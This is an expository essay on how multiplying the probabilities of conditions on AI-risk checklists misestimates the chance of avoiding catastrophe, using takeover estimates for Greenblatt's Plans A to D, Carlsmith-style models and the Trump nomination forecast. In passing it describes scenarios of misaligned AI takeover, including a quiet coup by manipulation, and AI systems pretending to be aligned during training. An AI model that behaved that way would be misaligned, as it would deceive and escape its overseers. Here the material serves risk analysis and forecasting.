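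Multiplying the penalties for separate failures makes the estimate too low when those penalties overlap. If researchers never find a working alignment method, it does no further harm that companies would have been too hurried to use one. Each failure alone might cut the chance of success to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and both together might also cut it to a fifth, whereas multiplying would cut it to a twenty-fifth. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, the correct estimate is 40%, and multiplying gives 36%.

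These interactions concern how failures affect the chance of success. Separately, the conditions may tend to hold or fail together, which can change the estimate even when the penalties multiply exactly.

### When the joint probability is a ceiling, a floor or neither

Many readers take the joint probability of a list as an upper limit on the chance of success, even if they distrust the exact number. Whether it is one depends on what kind of list it is. Write J for the joint probability, s again for the chance of success if all the conditions hold, and f for the chance of success if at least one fails. The two-part formula that relates a list to success then becomes

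P(S) = Js + (1 − J)f

If every condition is strictly necessary, f is zero and P(S) = Js, so the joint probability J is an upper bound on P(S). If the conditions together guarantee success but aren't all necessary, s is one and P(S) = J + (1 − J)f, so J is a lower bound.

| | Every condition is necessary | Some condition isn't necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Together they guarantee success** | J equals P(S) | J is a floor |
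| **They don't guarantee success** | J is a ceiling | J is no bound |

Most published lists probably belong in the bottom right-hand cell. With J at 20%, s at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the chance of success is 14%, which is below J. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.3, it is 42%, more than twice J. Without some estimate of s and f, a reader can't tell whether the chance of success is above or below J.

Success can't be more likely than the joint probability of its necessary conditions. Reclassifying some conditions as merely helpful therefore leaves a ceiling on the probability of success, though usually a much higher one. With ten independent necessary conditions at 80% each, the ceiling is about 11%. If an author can defend only three of them as strictly necessary, it rises to 0.8³, or about 51%.

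A similar upper bound applies when the items on a list are nearly necessary. If J, the chance that every item holds, is 3%, and the chance of success with something missing is at most 2%, then P(S) is at most 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or just under 5%. Allowing that 2% raises the limit from 3% by more than half, because something is missing in 97% of futures.

### Fallback probabilities close to zero

A pessimist may accept this algebra but reply that it changes nothing, because the fallback probabilities are close to zero. The view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, supports this reply. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. On that view, most ways to do without a listed condition depend on luck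 that people would not have with such an AI.

The reply may be correct, but it needs a number. For the mistaken estimate to be within 10% of the correct one, in the sense that the correction factor stays below 1.1, r has to satisfy

r < 0.1p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this means a ratio below 0.1. At p = 0.3, the ratio must be below about 0.043, so if success is 60% likely with the condition, it must be less than 2.6% likely without it. At p = 0.1, the ratio must be below about 0.011. The less likely the pessimist thinks a condition is, the closer to strictly necessary it must be for the shortcut to work.

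The limits are even tighter for a whole list because the correction factors multiply. If five conditions each have a probability of 50% and a ratio of 0.1, the strict product is too low by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. To keep the total error below 10%, the ratio for each condition must be below about 0.019.

Believing that "the expected outcome is extinction" doesn't guarantee that the ratio is small enough to treat a condition as required. Consider the condition "governments halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe", with a 30% chance of holding and a 50% chance of success if it does. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely without a halt has a fallback probability of at most 5% and a ratio of at most 0.1. At that limit the correct estimate is 18.5%, while treating the halt as required gives 15%. That error is noticeable, but 3.5 points will seldom change anyone's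 mind about whether the situation is dangerous. For someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without a halt, the ratio is at most 0.02 and the correction is trivial.

The opposite mistake, treating a necessary condition as merely helpful, is just as easy to make. If the shared safety research in the earlier example were necessary, the correct estimate would be 18%, but an estimator who gave it a fallback probability of 20% out of general hopefulness would report 32%. The error is larger on a longer list. If all five conditions are necessary, anyone who gives each a default ratio of 0.5 reports 23.7% instead of 3.1%.

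A condition is most clearly required when it restates the definition of success, such as "no AI system seizes lasting control", because the probability of success without it is exactly zero. A condition can also be required because every substitute depends on it, as two spare pumps depend on the same power supply. The hope that something else will turn up is a reason to look for a substitute, but an estimator who has looked and found none should set the probability of success without the condition near zero.

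### Conditions that come in degrees

Most conditions on AI lists can be met to different degrees, rather than simply holding or failing as assumed so far. Governments can regulate AI strictly, loosely or hardly at all, and companies can devote half of their computing power to safety, or 1%.

In the 2025 post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Plan D is roughly the present situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt put the risk at about 7% under Plan A and about 45% under Plan D.

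If success means no AI takeover, these figures give a = 0.93 for Plan A and b = 0.55 when the alternative is Plan D. The fallback ratio is about 0.59, so the agreement helps a great deal but is far from required. Suppose the agreement has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D is the only alternative. A reader who treated "the world needs Plan A" as a strict requirement would report a 9% chance of avoiding takeover, while Greenblatt's figures imply 59%.

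Greenblatt later raised the Plan A figure to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. The revised Plan A figure was for a scenario that *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to verify each other's AI computing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, estimated how each of several plans would turn out if governments or companies attempted it from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these estimates and the range of probabilities that five of the six gave for each plan actually happening. The last column of the table below contains invented probabilities that fit within those ranges and add up to 100%. It leaves out an indefinite halt, for which Lifland gave no comparable estimate.

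| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Illustrative probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 10% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 20% |
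| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

For a condition with several levels, the estimator multiplies the probability of each level by the chance of success at that level and adds the results. The table gives a 39.2% chance of avoiding takeover. Treating Plan A as required counts only the first row and gives 7.2%, which is too low by a factor of more than five. Treating "some deliberate slowdown" as required counts every row except Plan D and gives 29.2%, which is too low by a factor of about 1.3. The fallback ratio is close to 0.5 in both cases, so the errors differ mainly because Plan A has a probability of 10% and some deliberate slowdown has a probability of 60%. An author who has to turn a graded condition into a yes-or-no item will therefore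 usually distort the estimate less by choosing a low threshold.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first thought was that too many unlikely things had to go right, though he still thinks it is a good plan. Greenblatt comments that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification and transparency alone would help a lot. If that is right, most of the plan's details have fallback ratios well above zero, and multiplying their probabilities would badly underestimate how much good an attempt could do.

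Even Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work as written, thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut development down completely. He believes a shutdown has a chance of working.

The individual estimates Hamamoto reports for the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. They are nearly the same if the condition holds and differ mostly in the fallback probability. Kokotajlo's figures imply that the chance under Plan D is 0.12 to 0.14 times the chance under Plan A. Even with a ratio that low, if Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, treating it as required makes the overall estimate too low by a factor of at least two, even if every other future goes as badly as Plan D.

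### What securing a condition is worth

The difference a − b measures the benefit of making a condition hold. Since P(S) = pa + (1 − p)b, raising p by one percentage point raises the chance of success by a − b percentage points. In the example of shared safety research, a − b is 0.4, so a campaign that raises the chance of sharing from 30% to 40% raises the chance of success by four points. Someone who treats sharing as required sets b to zero and so expects a gain of six points.

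Lifland's figures put the difference between Plan A and Plan D at 47 points. Greenblatt's earlier figures put it at 38 points and the later ones at 26, so the revision reduced Plan A's advantage by about a third, but Plan A is still clearly better.

This reading of a − b assumes that the condition causes the improvement. Political will is probably partly a cause and partly a sign that things will go well, since a world that can agree on a verified slowdown is likely to be more competent in other ways too. The difference also leaves out the cost of bringing the condition about. Money is better spent on a condition worth five points that a small team could bring about than on one worth 40 that nobody can influence.

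A merely helpful condition can be a better one to work on than a strictly necessary one. If success is only 5% likely even when the necessary condition holds, making that condition certain adds at most five percentage points to the chance of success. A helpful condition that raises the chance from 40% to 60% can add up to twenty.

When there are several conditions, treating them all as required can make each one look less worth securing. In the earlier example of five conditions at 50% each, if all five are strictly necessary, making one certain raises the chance of success from 3.1% to 6.3%. The gain is only about three points because at least one of the other four will probably fail. If each condition has a fallback ratio of 0.5, the chance rises from 23.7% to 31.6%, a gain of about eight points. A funder who wrongly believes all five are necessary might conclude that no single project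 is worth the money.

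## Demoting or dropping one condition under different kinds of dependence

Conditions for a good outcome are seldom independent. A government that can enforce safety rules on AI companies is probably better than average at other things too, such as keeping secrets. Other conditions conflict, as when giving outsiders more access to inspect an AI system makes it easier to steal. These links affect how likely all the conditions on a list are to hold, and how much that estimate rises when an estimator decides that one of them isn't necessary.

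An estimator *demotes* a condition by reclassifying it from strictly necessary to probability-raising, and *drops* it by removing it from the list as irrelevant.

Suppose an invented list has five conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, and success is certain if all five hold:

- C1: alignment methods work
- C2: the leading companies use them
- C3: governments enforce safety rules
- C4: outside researchers can inspect the most capable systems
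- C5: nobody steals those systems

An estimator doubts that C5 is necessary. Write J₅ for the probability that all five conditions hold, and J₄ for the probability that C1 to C4 hold, whatever happens to C5. The difference, J₄ − J₅, is the probability that C5 is the only condition to fail. If C5 is required, those futures count for nothing. If the estimator drops C5, they count in full, and if the estimator demotes it, they count in proportion to its fallback ratio r:

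P(S) = J₅ + r(J₄ − J₅)

With r = 0.5, demoting C5 always puts the estimate halfway between J₅ and J₄. Everything else depends on how the conditions are linked.

### Four kinds of dependence

If the conditions are independent, J₅ is again 3.1%. Dropping C5 gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and demoting it gives 4.7%.

Now suppose the conditions share a common factor, an underlying fact that makes them more or less likely together. There is a 40% chance that the world is generally competent, and in a competent world each condition has a 90% chance. To keep each condition at 50% overall, its chance in a less competent world, x, must satisfy 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6x = 0.5, so x is 0.14/0.6, or about 0.233. Within each kind of world, the conditions are independent. Then

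J₅ = 0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.233⁵ = 0.2362 + 0.0004 = 23.7%

J₄ = 0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.233⁴ = 0.2624 + 0.0018 = 26.4%

Demoting C5 gives 25.0%. Almost all of that probability comes from the competent world, because in a world where each task succeeds less than a quarter of the time, five tasks will hardly ever all succeed.

Under perfect positive dependence, the five conditions always hold or fail together, so J₅ and J₄ are both 50%. C5 never fails alone, so neither demoting nor dropping it changes anything.

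Finally, suppose C4 and C5 exclude each other, because any access that is enough for inspectors would also let thieves in. Each has a 50% chance, so exactly one of them holds in every future. The other three conditions are independent. J₅ is zero, J₄ is still 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and demoting C5 gives 3.1%.

| Dependence | All five required | C5 demoted (r = 0.5) | C5 dropped | Chance of C5 if C1 to C4 hold |
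|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 4.7% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Common factor | 23.7% | 25.0% | 26.4% | 90% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| C4 and C5 exclude each other, the rest independent | 0% | 3.1% | 6.25% | 0% |

Every row has the same five conditions, each with a 50% probability. A reader who knows only those five numbers can't tell whether the probability of meeting all five conditions is 0% or 50%.

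### Why the gain shrinks or grows

The pattern follows from the last column. Since J₅ = J₄ × P(C5 | C1 to C4), dropping C5 divides the estimate by the chance that C5 holds given that the others do. Under independence that chance is 50%, so the estimate doubles. In the common-factor example, a future in which the first four conditions hold is almost certainly (99.3%) a competent one, so C5 very probably holds too, and dropping it raises the estimate by only about 12%.

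An estimator can therefore find out how much an item matters without modeling the whole list, by asking how likely they would think the item was if they learned that everything else on the list had gone right. If the answer is near 100%, there is little to gain by arguing about whether the item is necessary. If it is near zero, the item accounts for most of the list's low overall probability, and whether it is necessary deserves a close look.

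Positive dependence always makes the proportional gain smaller in examples like these, but the gain in percentage points can be larger or smaller than under independence. With five conditions, dropping one adds 3.1 points under independence and 2.8 points under the common factor. With ten, it adds 0.1 points under independence, because the starting estimate is tiny, and 1.5 points under the common factor.

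Conflict has the opposite effect, even when it is partial. Suppose C5 has a 20% chance if C4 holds and an 80% chance if C4 fails, so its overall probability is still 50%. J₅ is then 0.5⁴ × 0.2, or 1.25%, and dropping C5 multiplies the estimate by five. This effect requires dropping one of the two conflicting conditions. If C4 and C5 exclude each other completely, dropping C1 leaves the estimate at zero.

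Conflicts between safety measures are easy to overlook. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the four layers of safety in *AI Survival Stories*, describes how a push for a ban on AI research could make later oversight harder. In this scenario, a frightening accident persuades people to try for a ban, and funding disappears. Someone still builds a very powerful AI, mostly by letting AI systems improve themselves, but the methods for controlling it are out of date. If a list required both an early attempt at a ban and up-to-date methods of control, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the list look easier to satisfy than it is.

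The ratio r = 0.5 compares the chances of success in futures that differ only in C5, with the other four conditions holding. Under dependence, it differs from the ratio of the overall chances of success with and without C5. In the common-factor example with C5 demoted, success is 47.3% likely if C5 holds and 2.8% likely if it fails, a ratio of 0.06. The failure of C5 does limited harm by itself, but it is a sign of a less competent world in which the other conditions have probably failed too. The formula J₅ + r(J₄ − J₅) requires 0.5, while the earlier correction factor for a single condition requires 0.06. Using 0.06 in the formula would count the correlation twice, and using 0.5 in the correction factor would leave it out.

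### When the items are not equally likely

Conditions with different probabilities can't hold in exactly the same futures, so perfect positive dependence between them means that whenever a less likely condition holds, all the more likely ones do too. If all possible futures were lined up from best-run to worst-run, a condition with a 50% chance would hold in the better half, and a condition with a 20% chance would hold only in the best fifth.

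Suppose one condition has a 20% chance and the other four have 50% each. All five hold in the best fifth of futures, so J₅ is 20%. Dropping one of the 50% conditions leaves the estimate at 20%, because the least likely condition still limits it. Dropping the 20% condition raises the estimate to 50%, and demoting it with r = 0.5 gives 35%.

If the same five conditions were independent, J₅ would be 1.25%. Dropping the 20% item would still raise it the most, to 6.25%, but dropping a 50% item would also raise it, to 2.5%.

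The same arithmetic applies to deciding which condition to improve. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths consider two independent catastrophes, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with a 40% chance. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6%, chance of surviving both. Raising the 40% to 80% gives 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%, so the 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one. In their experiment, participants who divided a fixed budget among several such risks spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that were hardest to survive.

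Under perfect positive dependence, the contrast would be sharper. The overall chance of survival would start at 4%, the lower of the two figures. The improvement to the worse risk would raise it to 9%, and the improvement to the other would leave it unchanged. But the effect nearly disappears when every risk is small. Elga notes in a discussion of the study that for independent risks with survival probabilities above 90%, the choice of which one to reduce makes only a modest difference.

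### Limits that hold under any dependence

An estimator who has no idea how the conditions are linked can still put limits on the joint probability. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, use only the separate probabilities. For n conditions with joint probability J,

max(0, P(C1) + ... + P(Cn) − (n − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(P(C1), ..., P(Cn))

The upper bound on J, the probability that all the conditions hold, is the probability of the least likely condition. The lower bound is one minus the sum of the probabilities that each condition fails, because the chance that at least one fails can't be greater than that sum.

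| Five conditions, each with probability | Lowest possible J | J if independent | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |

At 0.5, the bounds are too wide to be of much use, and the earlier examples reach both ends. At 0.99, they are narrow enough that an estimator can ignore dependence. The conditions on a pessimistic list usually fall in the middle of the range, where dependence matters most.

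A similar limit applies to dropping a condition. The gain from dropping C is the probability that C fails while all the other conditions hold. That can't be greater than the probability that C fails, so

gain from dropping C ≤ 1 − P(C)

Dropping a condition with a 90% chance of holding therefore adds at most 10 percentage points, whatever the dependence, and demoting it adds at most r times as much. The gain also can't exceed J₄, because the other conditions still have to hold. For a condition with a 50% chance, the limit is 50 points. The gain reaches that limit in the extreme case where C1 to C4 always hold or fail together and C5 holds exactly when they fail, because the full list then has no chance of holding and the list without C5 has a 50% chance.

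An estimator can't always settle the matter by judging how closely each pair of conditions is linked. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and let A be "the first lands heads", B be "the second lands heads" and C be "the two coins match". Each has a 50% chance, and any two of them are independent. Yet whenever A and B hold, C must hold too, so all three hold 25% of the time, not the 12.5% that multiplying their chances would give. If C is instead "the two coins differ", the three never hold together, although every pair is still independent.

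Reliability engineers face the same difficulty. In *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, Torrado (2026) works through a case in which an interaction among four components changes the system's reliability, although every pair looks as it did before. The question about one item given all the others avoids this problem because it doesn't proceed pair by pair.

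### Any four of the five

Dropping C5 means claiming that one particular condition doesn't matter. It is a different claim that any one of the five may fail because the other four can make up for it. In that case the conditions are limited substitutes for one another, and success requires at least four of the five.

If the five conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, all 32 combinations of outcomes are equally likely. If C5 is dropped, two of them count as success, the one where all five conditions hold and the one where only C5 fails. If any four conditions are enough, six count as success, the one where all five hold and the five where exactly one fails. The chance of success is then 6/32, or 18.75%, three times the 6.25% from dropping one particular condition.

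An estimator should check which of the two claims the evidence supports. Evidence that people could survive the theft of a model is a reason to drop or demote C5, but not a reason to think they could survive if alignment methods didn't work.

Engineers call a system that works whenever at least k of its n components work a *k-out-of-n system*. A string of old Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb fails is a five-out-of-five system if it has five bulbs. A room with five separate lamps is a one-out-of-five system if a single lamp gives enough light. If the components are independent and each works with probability p, the chance that the system works is

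the sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j components out of n. With n = 5, k = 4 and p = 0.5, this is 5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵, or 18.75% again.

A single event that disables several components, such as the loss of a power supply that two pumps share, is a *common-cause failure*. Risk assessments for nuclear power plants model such failures explicitly. The common factor in the five-condition example works the same way, except that it can also make all five conditions hold at once.

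Torrado proves that dependence of this kind can't help every k-out-of-n system at once. If it makes some of them more reliable, it must make others less reliable, and across all values of k the gains and losses cancel exactly. The five conditions show how:

| Success requires at least | Independent | Common factor | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 96.9% | 84.1% | −12.8 |
| 2 of 5 | 81.3% | 59.9% | −21.3 |
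| 3 of 5 | 50.0% | 44.9% | −5.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 37.5% | +18.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 23.7% | +20.5 |

A future in which three conditions hold counts toward "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three", so it counts three times. Each column therefore adds up to the average number of conditions that hold. That average is 2.5 in both columns, because every condition has a 50% chance in both.

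The top row applies to someone who relies on several safeguards, any one of which would prevent a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

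Dung and Mai then compare seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as AI systems learning early in training to pretend to be aligned. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. For instance, training on human ratings and training on another AI's ratings have almost the same weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and, as they stress, exploratory, so it supports the existence of a common factor better than it supports any particular number.

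Correlation therefore weakens both the optimist's argument that so many safeguards can't all fail and the pessimist's argument that so many requirements can't all hold. A writer who points to shared weaknesses when criticizing layers of defense, but then multiplies the probabilities of requirements as if they were independent, is using whichever assumption gives the gloomier answer. An optimist can make the reverse mistake by treating safeguards as independent and requirements as correlated.

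One condition can also partly substitute for another. Alex Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022), inspired by a conversation with Soares, groups the requirements into technical alignment, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organizations that could deploy AGI. Lintz supposes that survival takes 100 "pillar points". Three moderate successes might supply 33, 33 and 34 points, or one overwhelming success might supply 90 and the others 5 each. Each pillar must supply at least a few points, since even a cheap and complete solution to alignment is no use if nobody adopts it.

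Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three pillars independently scores 10, 35 or 60 points, with equal probability. If success requires every pillar to score at least 35, its probability is 8/27, or 30%. If success requires only a total of at least 100, the probability is 17/27, or 63%, because a 60 on one pillar can make up for a 10 on another if the remaining pillar scores at least 35. But if the three pillars always score the same, both rules give 67%, because there is never a strong pillar to make up for a weak one.

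Lintz expects the pillars to be correlated, and warns that if each of the three has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed isn't 10% × 10% × 10%. Part of the correlation comes from a common factor, since a more competent world would do better on all three. Another part comes from success on one pillar causing success on another. For example, if researchers could reliably read an AI's mind, anyone deciding whether to deploy it could check what it was thinking.

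### Lists whose numbers are already conditional

A list of probabilities built with the chain rule already allows for dependence, because each probability is conditional on the items before it. But removing an item from such a list is harder than it looks.

Take three conditions with these probabilities:

- P(C1) = 0.5
- P(C2 | C1) = 0.5
- P(C3 | C1 and C2) = 0.8

The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. A critic shows that C2 isn't necessary, drops it, and multiplies the remaining numbers to get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. But the 0.8 was the probability of C3 in futures where C2 holds. Without C2 on the list, the estimate also has to cover futures where C2 fails, and C3 may be much less likely in those.

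Suppose P(C3 | C1 and not C2) is 0.2. The critic needs the probability of C3 given C1 alone, which is an average over the two cases:

P(C3 | C1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The correct estimate without C2 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so deleting C2 adds five points, not twenty. Demoting C2 without adjusting the 0.8 causes the same kind of error. With r = 0.5, replacing the 0.5 for C2 with 0.75 gives 30%, but the correct figure is 20% plus half of the extra five points, or 22.5%.

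The careless answer is too high whenever the deleted item's failure makes the later items less likely, and too low if the items conflict. For example, if P(C3 | C1 and not C2) is 0.9, the correct estimate is 42.5%.

Putting the condition whose necessity is in doubt last avoids the problem. If C2 is moved to the end, the same three conditions have P(C1) = 0.5, P(C3 | C1) = 0.5 and P(C2 | C1 and C3) = 0.8. The product is still 20%, but no other number depends on C2, so the estimator can cross it out and get 25%. The estimator still has to estimate P(C3 | C1), but can't forget to do so with this order.

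*A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents an interactive model, based on Carlsmith's premises for disaster, in which each step is conditional on the one before: someone builds an AI system that can plan and strategize, the system is misaligned, it causes enormous damage once deployed, and the damage is beyond recovery.

Participants in a workshop on the model objected to the step in which the system causes a trillion dollars of damage on the way to a takeover, because they thought it fitted some scenarios badly, such as a quiet coup by manipulation and economic pressure. That is a good reason to doubt that the step is necessary. But anyone who deletes it has to re-estimate the probability of the next step, which changes from "the damage is beyond recovery, given a trillion dollars of damage" to "humans permanently lose control, given that a misaligned system is deployed".

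Suppose the damage has a 40% chance of happening, and that humans lose control half the time when it does. With the damage step in place, the chance of losing control after deployment is 20%. Deleting the step without adjusting the next probability raises the estimate to 50%. If a takeover without visible damage happens in 5% of the remaining cases, the correct estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%.

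The workshop participants also found the later steps hard to estimate, even with every step still on the list. To judge how likely a misaligned system is to cause great damage, they had to average over scenarios where other, aligned systems were already helping with defense, where earlier accidents had put everyone on guard, and where the dangerous system appeared almost without warning. Deleting a step adds still more scenarios to the average.

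A probability can also be labeled "conditional" even though nobody took the condition into account when estimating it. Cappelen and colleagues consider each of their four layers assuming that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. Grossi argues that 50% is too generous for the last layer, in which people detect and disable dangerous systems. The best tool for overseeing a very powerful AI is probably another AI, and that tool isn't available if alignment has failed.

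Grossi supposes that half of the possible methods of oversight depend on aligned AI. If alignment fails, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. If a third class of methods amounts to a ban on powerful AI, and the ban has also failed, the chance that oversight works falls to a third of the original 50%, and the chance of disaster is 10.4%.

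These figures depend on dividing the methods into equally likely classes, a practice that Grossi acknowledges is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues could also reply that a properly conditional 50% already takes the loss of aligned AI into account. The formula does call for a conditional probability, but the person filling in the numbers may not have estimated one. One check is to ask them for oversight's chance of success both if alignment fails and if it succeeds. Someone who answers 50% in both cases has probably not thought about the connection.

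### Soares on general competence

Soares, posting as So8res, anticipates the objection that he has multiplied correlated conditions. He says they are correlated mainly because "the world is derpy", meaning that institutions are generally bad at handling problems. His chief example is the US federal government's response to COVID-19, including restrictions on private testing. He also complains that much alignment work doesn't seem to engage with the problems he considers lethal.

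This is a common-factor argument, and Soares correctly concludes from it that the chance of survival is greater than the product of the chances of solving each problem. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. This is a substantial concession, since it means that a longer list isn't automatically a stronger argument for ruin.

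The size of the concession depends on what competence guarantees. In the five-condition example, a competent world meets each condition only 90% of the time. With 50 such conditions, the joint probability would be about 0.4 × 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.2%, far below the 40% chance of competence. The chance of competence is a lower bound on the joint probability only if "competent" means good enough to solve *all* the problems, however many there are. Soares may mean it that way, but then he is wrong about competence only if the world meets a very demanding standard, and the probability of that could be small just because the standard is so demanding.

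Soares is still pessimistic about the common factor itself. He thinks humanity is deep in a "competence-hole" and doubts that a shock would get it out. Some people hope that an alarming accident with AI will alert everyone to the danger, but he points out that the pandemic was a warning too, and that shocks tend to leave the world in some strange new state rather than a sensible one. He says his whole argument could fail only if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

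A made-up example shows how he can concede so much and still expect ruin. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a competent world, in which each of five conditions independently has a 90% chance of being met, and that in any other world each has a 5% chance. Each condition then has an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. Treating the five as independent overall and multiplying their probabilities gives about 0.004%. The correct joint probability is 5.9%, more than a thousand times higher, but failure is still 94% likely.

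On those numbers, demoting one of the five with r = 0.5 raises the estimate from 5.9% to 6.2%, and dropping it raises the estimate to 6.6%. Doubling the chance of a competent world, from 10% to 20%, raises the estimate to 11.8%. A critic who accepts Soares's account of the correlation should therefore argue mainly about how likely a competent world is, and much less about whether any one requirement is strictly necessary.

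But the critic doesn't have to accept that competence is one thing. In the same pandemic, companies developed effective vaccines and had them in use within a year, while official testing was in disarray. Technical skill and political skill may be largely separate, in which case the correlation is strong within each group of conditions and weak between them. In the original example, suppose two of the five conditions depend on technical competence and three on political competence, and that each kind independently has a 40% chance. The joint probability is then

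(0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.233²) × (0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.233³) = 0.357 × 0.299 = 10.7%

This is more than three times the 3.1% for independent conditions, but less than half the 23.7% for a single common factor. Separating the two kinds of competence therefore makes the full list less likely to hold than it is with a single factor. It also makes the classification of each condition matter more. Dropping one of the political conditions now raises the estimate by about a fifth, to 0.357², or 12.7%, compared with an increase of about a ninth with a single factor.

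## Assigning probabilities to the conditions without biasing the product

An estimator can classify every condition correctly and still ruin the estimate with badly chosen probabilities. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes how this usually happens. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. He finds three faults in such arguments:

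- People use the plain probability of a stage when they need its probability given that every earlier stage went through.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages don't have to happen.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle of the range, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable.

He adds that a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

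### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver named six stages that Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplying the six probabilities gives at most about 1.6%.

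By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

One surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low figure might not have been crazy in August. The 25% is much harder to defend. He thinks Silver probably imagined Trump as he saw him that summer, trying to collect delegates the next spring. Silver should have imagined a candidate who had just won four stages in a row.

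A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that in August there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance at each. Seen from August, every stage then has a 50% chance, as in Silver's forecast. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong:

| Stage | Chance seen from August | Chance if he has passed all the earlier stages |
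|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 11%, seven times the 1.6% from multiplying six probabilities of 50%. After the first four stages are passed, the chance of passing the other two is 72%, close to the market price.

The rule is hard to follow even for people who know it. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds far less when they imagine Trump winning four stages than when they watch him do it. The forecaster also has to work out why the earlier stages went well, and the reason may be one they never considered. Someone who has been wrong three times in a row should probably trust their model less on the fourth question, even if they don't know what is wrong with it.

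Earlier successes don't always make later ones more likely. Suppose an AI company has had three safety problems, and noticed and fixed each one. All three stages went well, but the company has never prevented a problem. If the next stage requires preventing one, its record is a reason to lower the probability that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky didn't think that treating optional stages as necessary played a critical role in Silver's mistake, although he had often seen that fault elsewhere. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, give it more weight. Multiplying six probabilities of one half assumes that losing any one stage ends the campaign, which they find poorly justified, and Trump's campaign survived losing Iowa. But they agree that the real problem was dependence between the stages, because passing one makes a candidate more likely to pass the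 others.

They also noticed an inconsistency that anyone could spot without knowing about politics. Every candidate had to get attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates, so the same method would have given each of them about a 2% chance. For the original 17 candidates, those chances add up to only 34%, but they should add up to 100% because somebody had to win. The average chance had to be about 6%, and Trump's lead in the polls suggested that his was higher.

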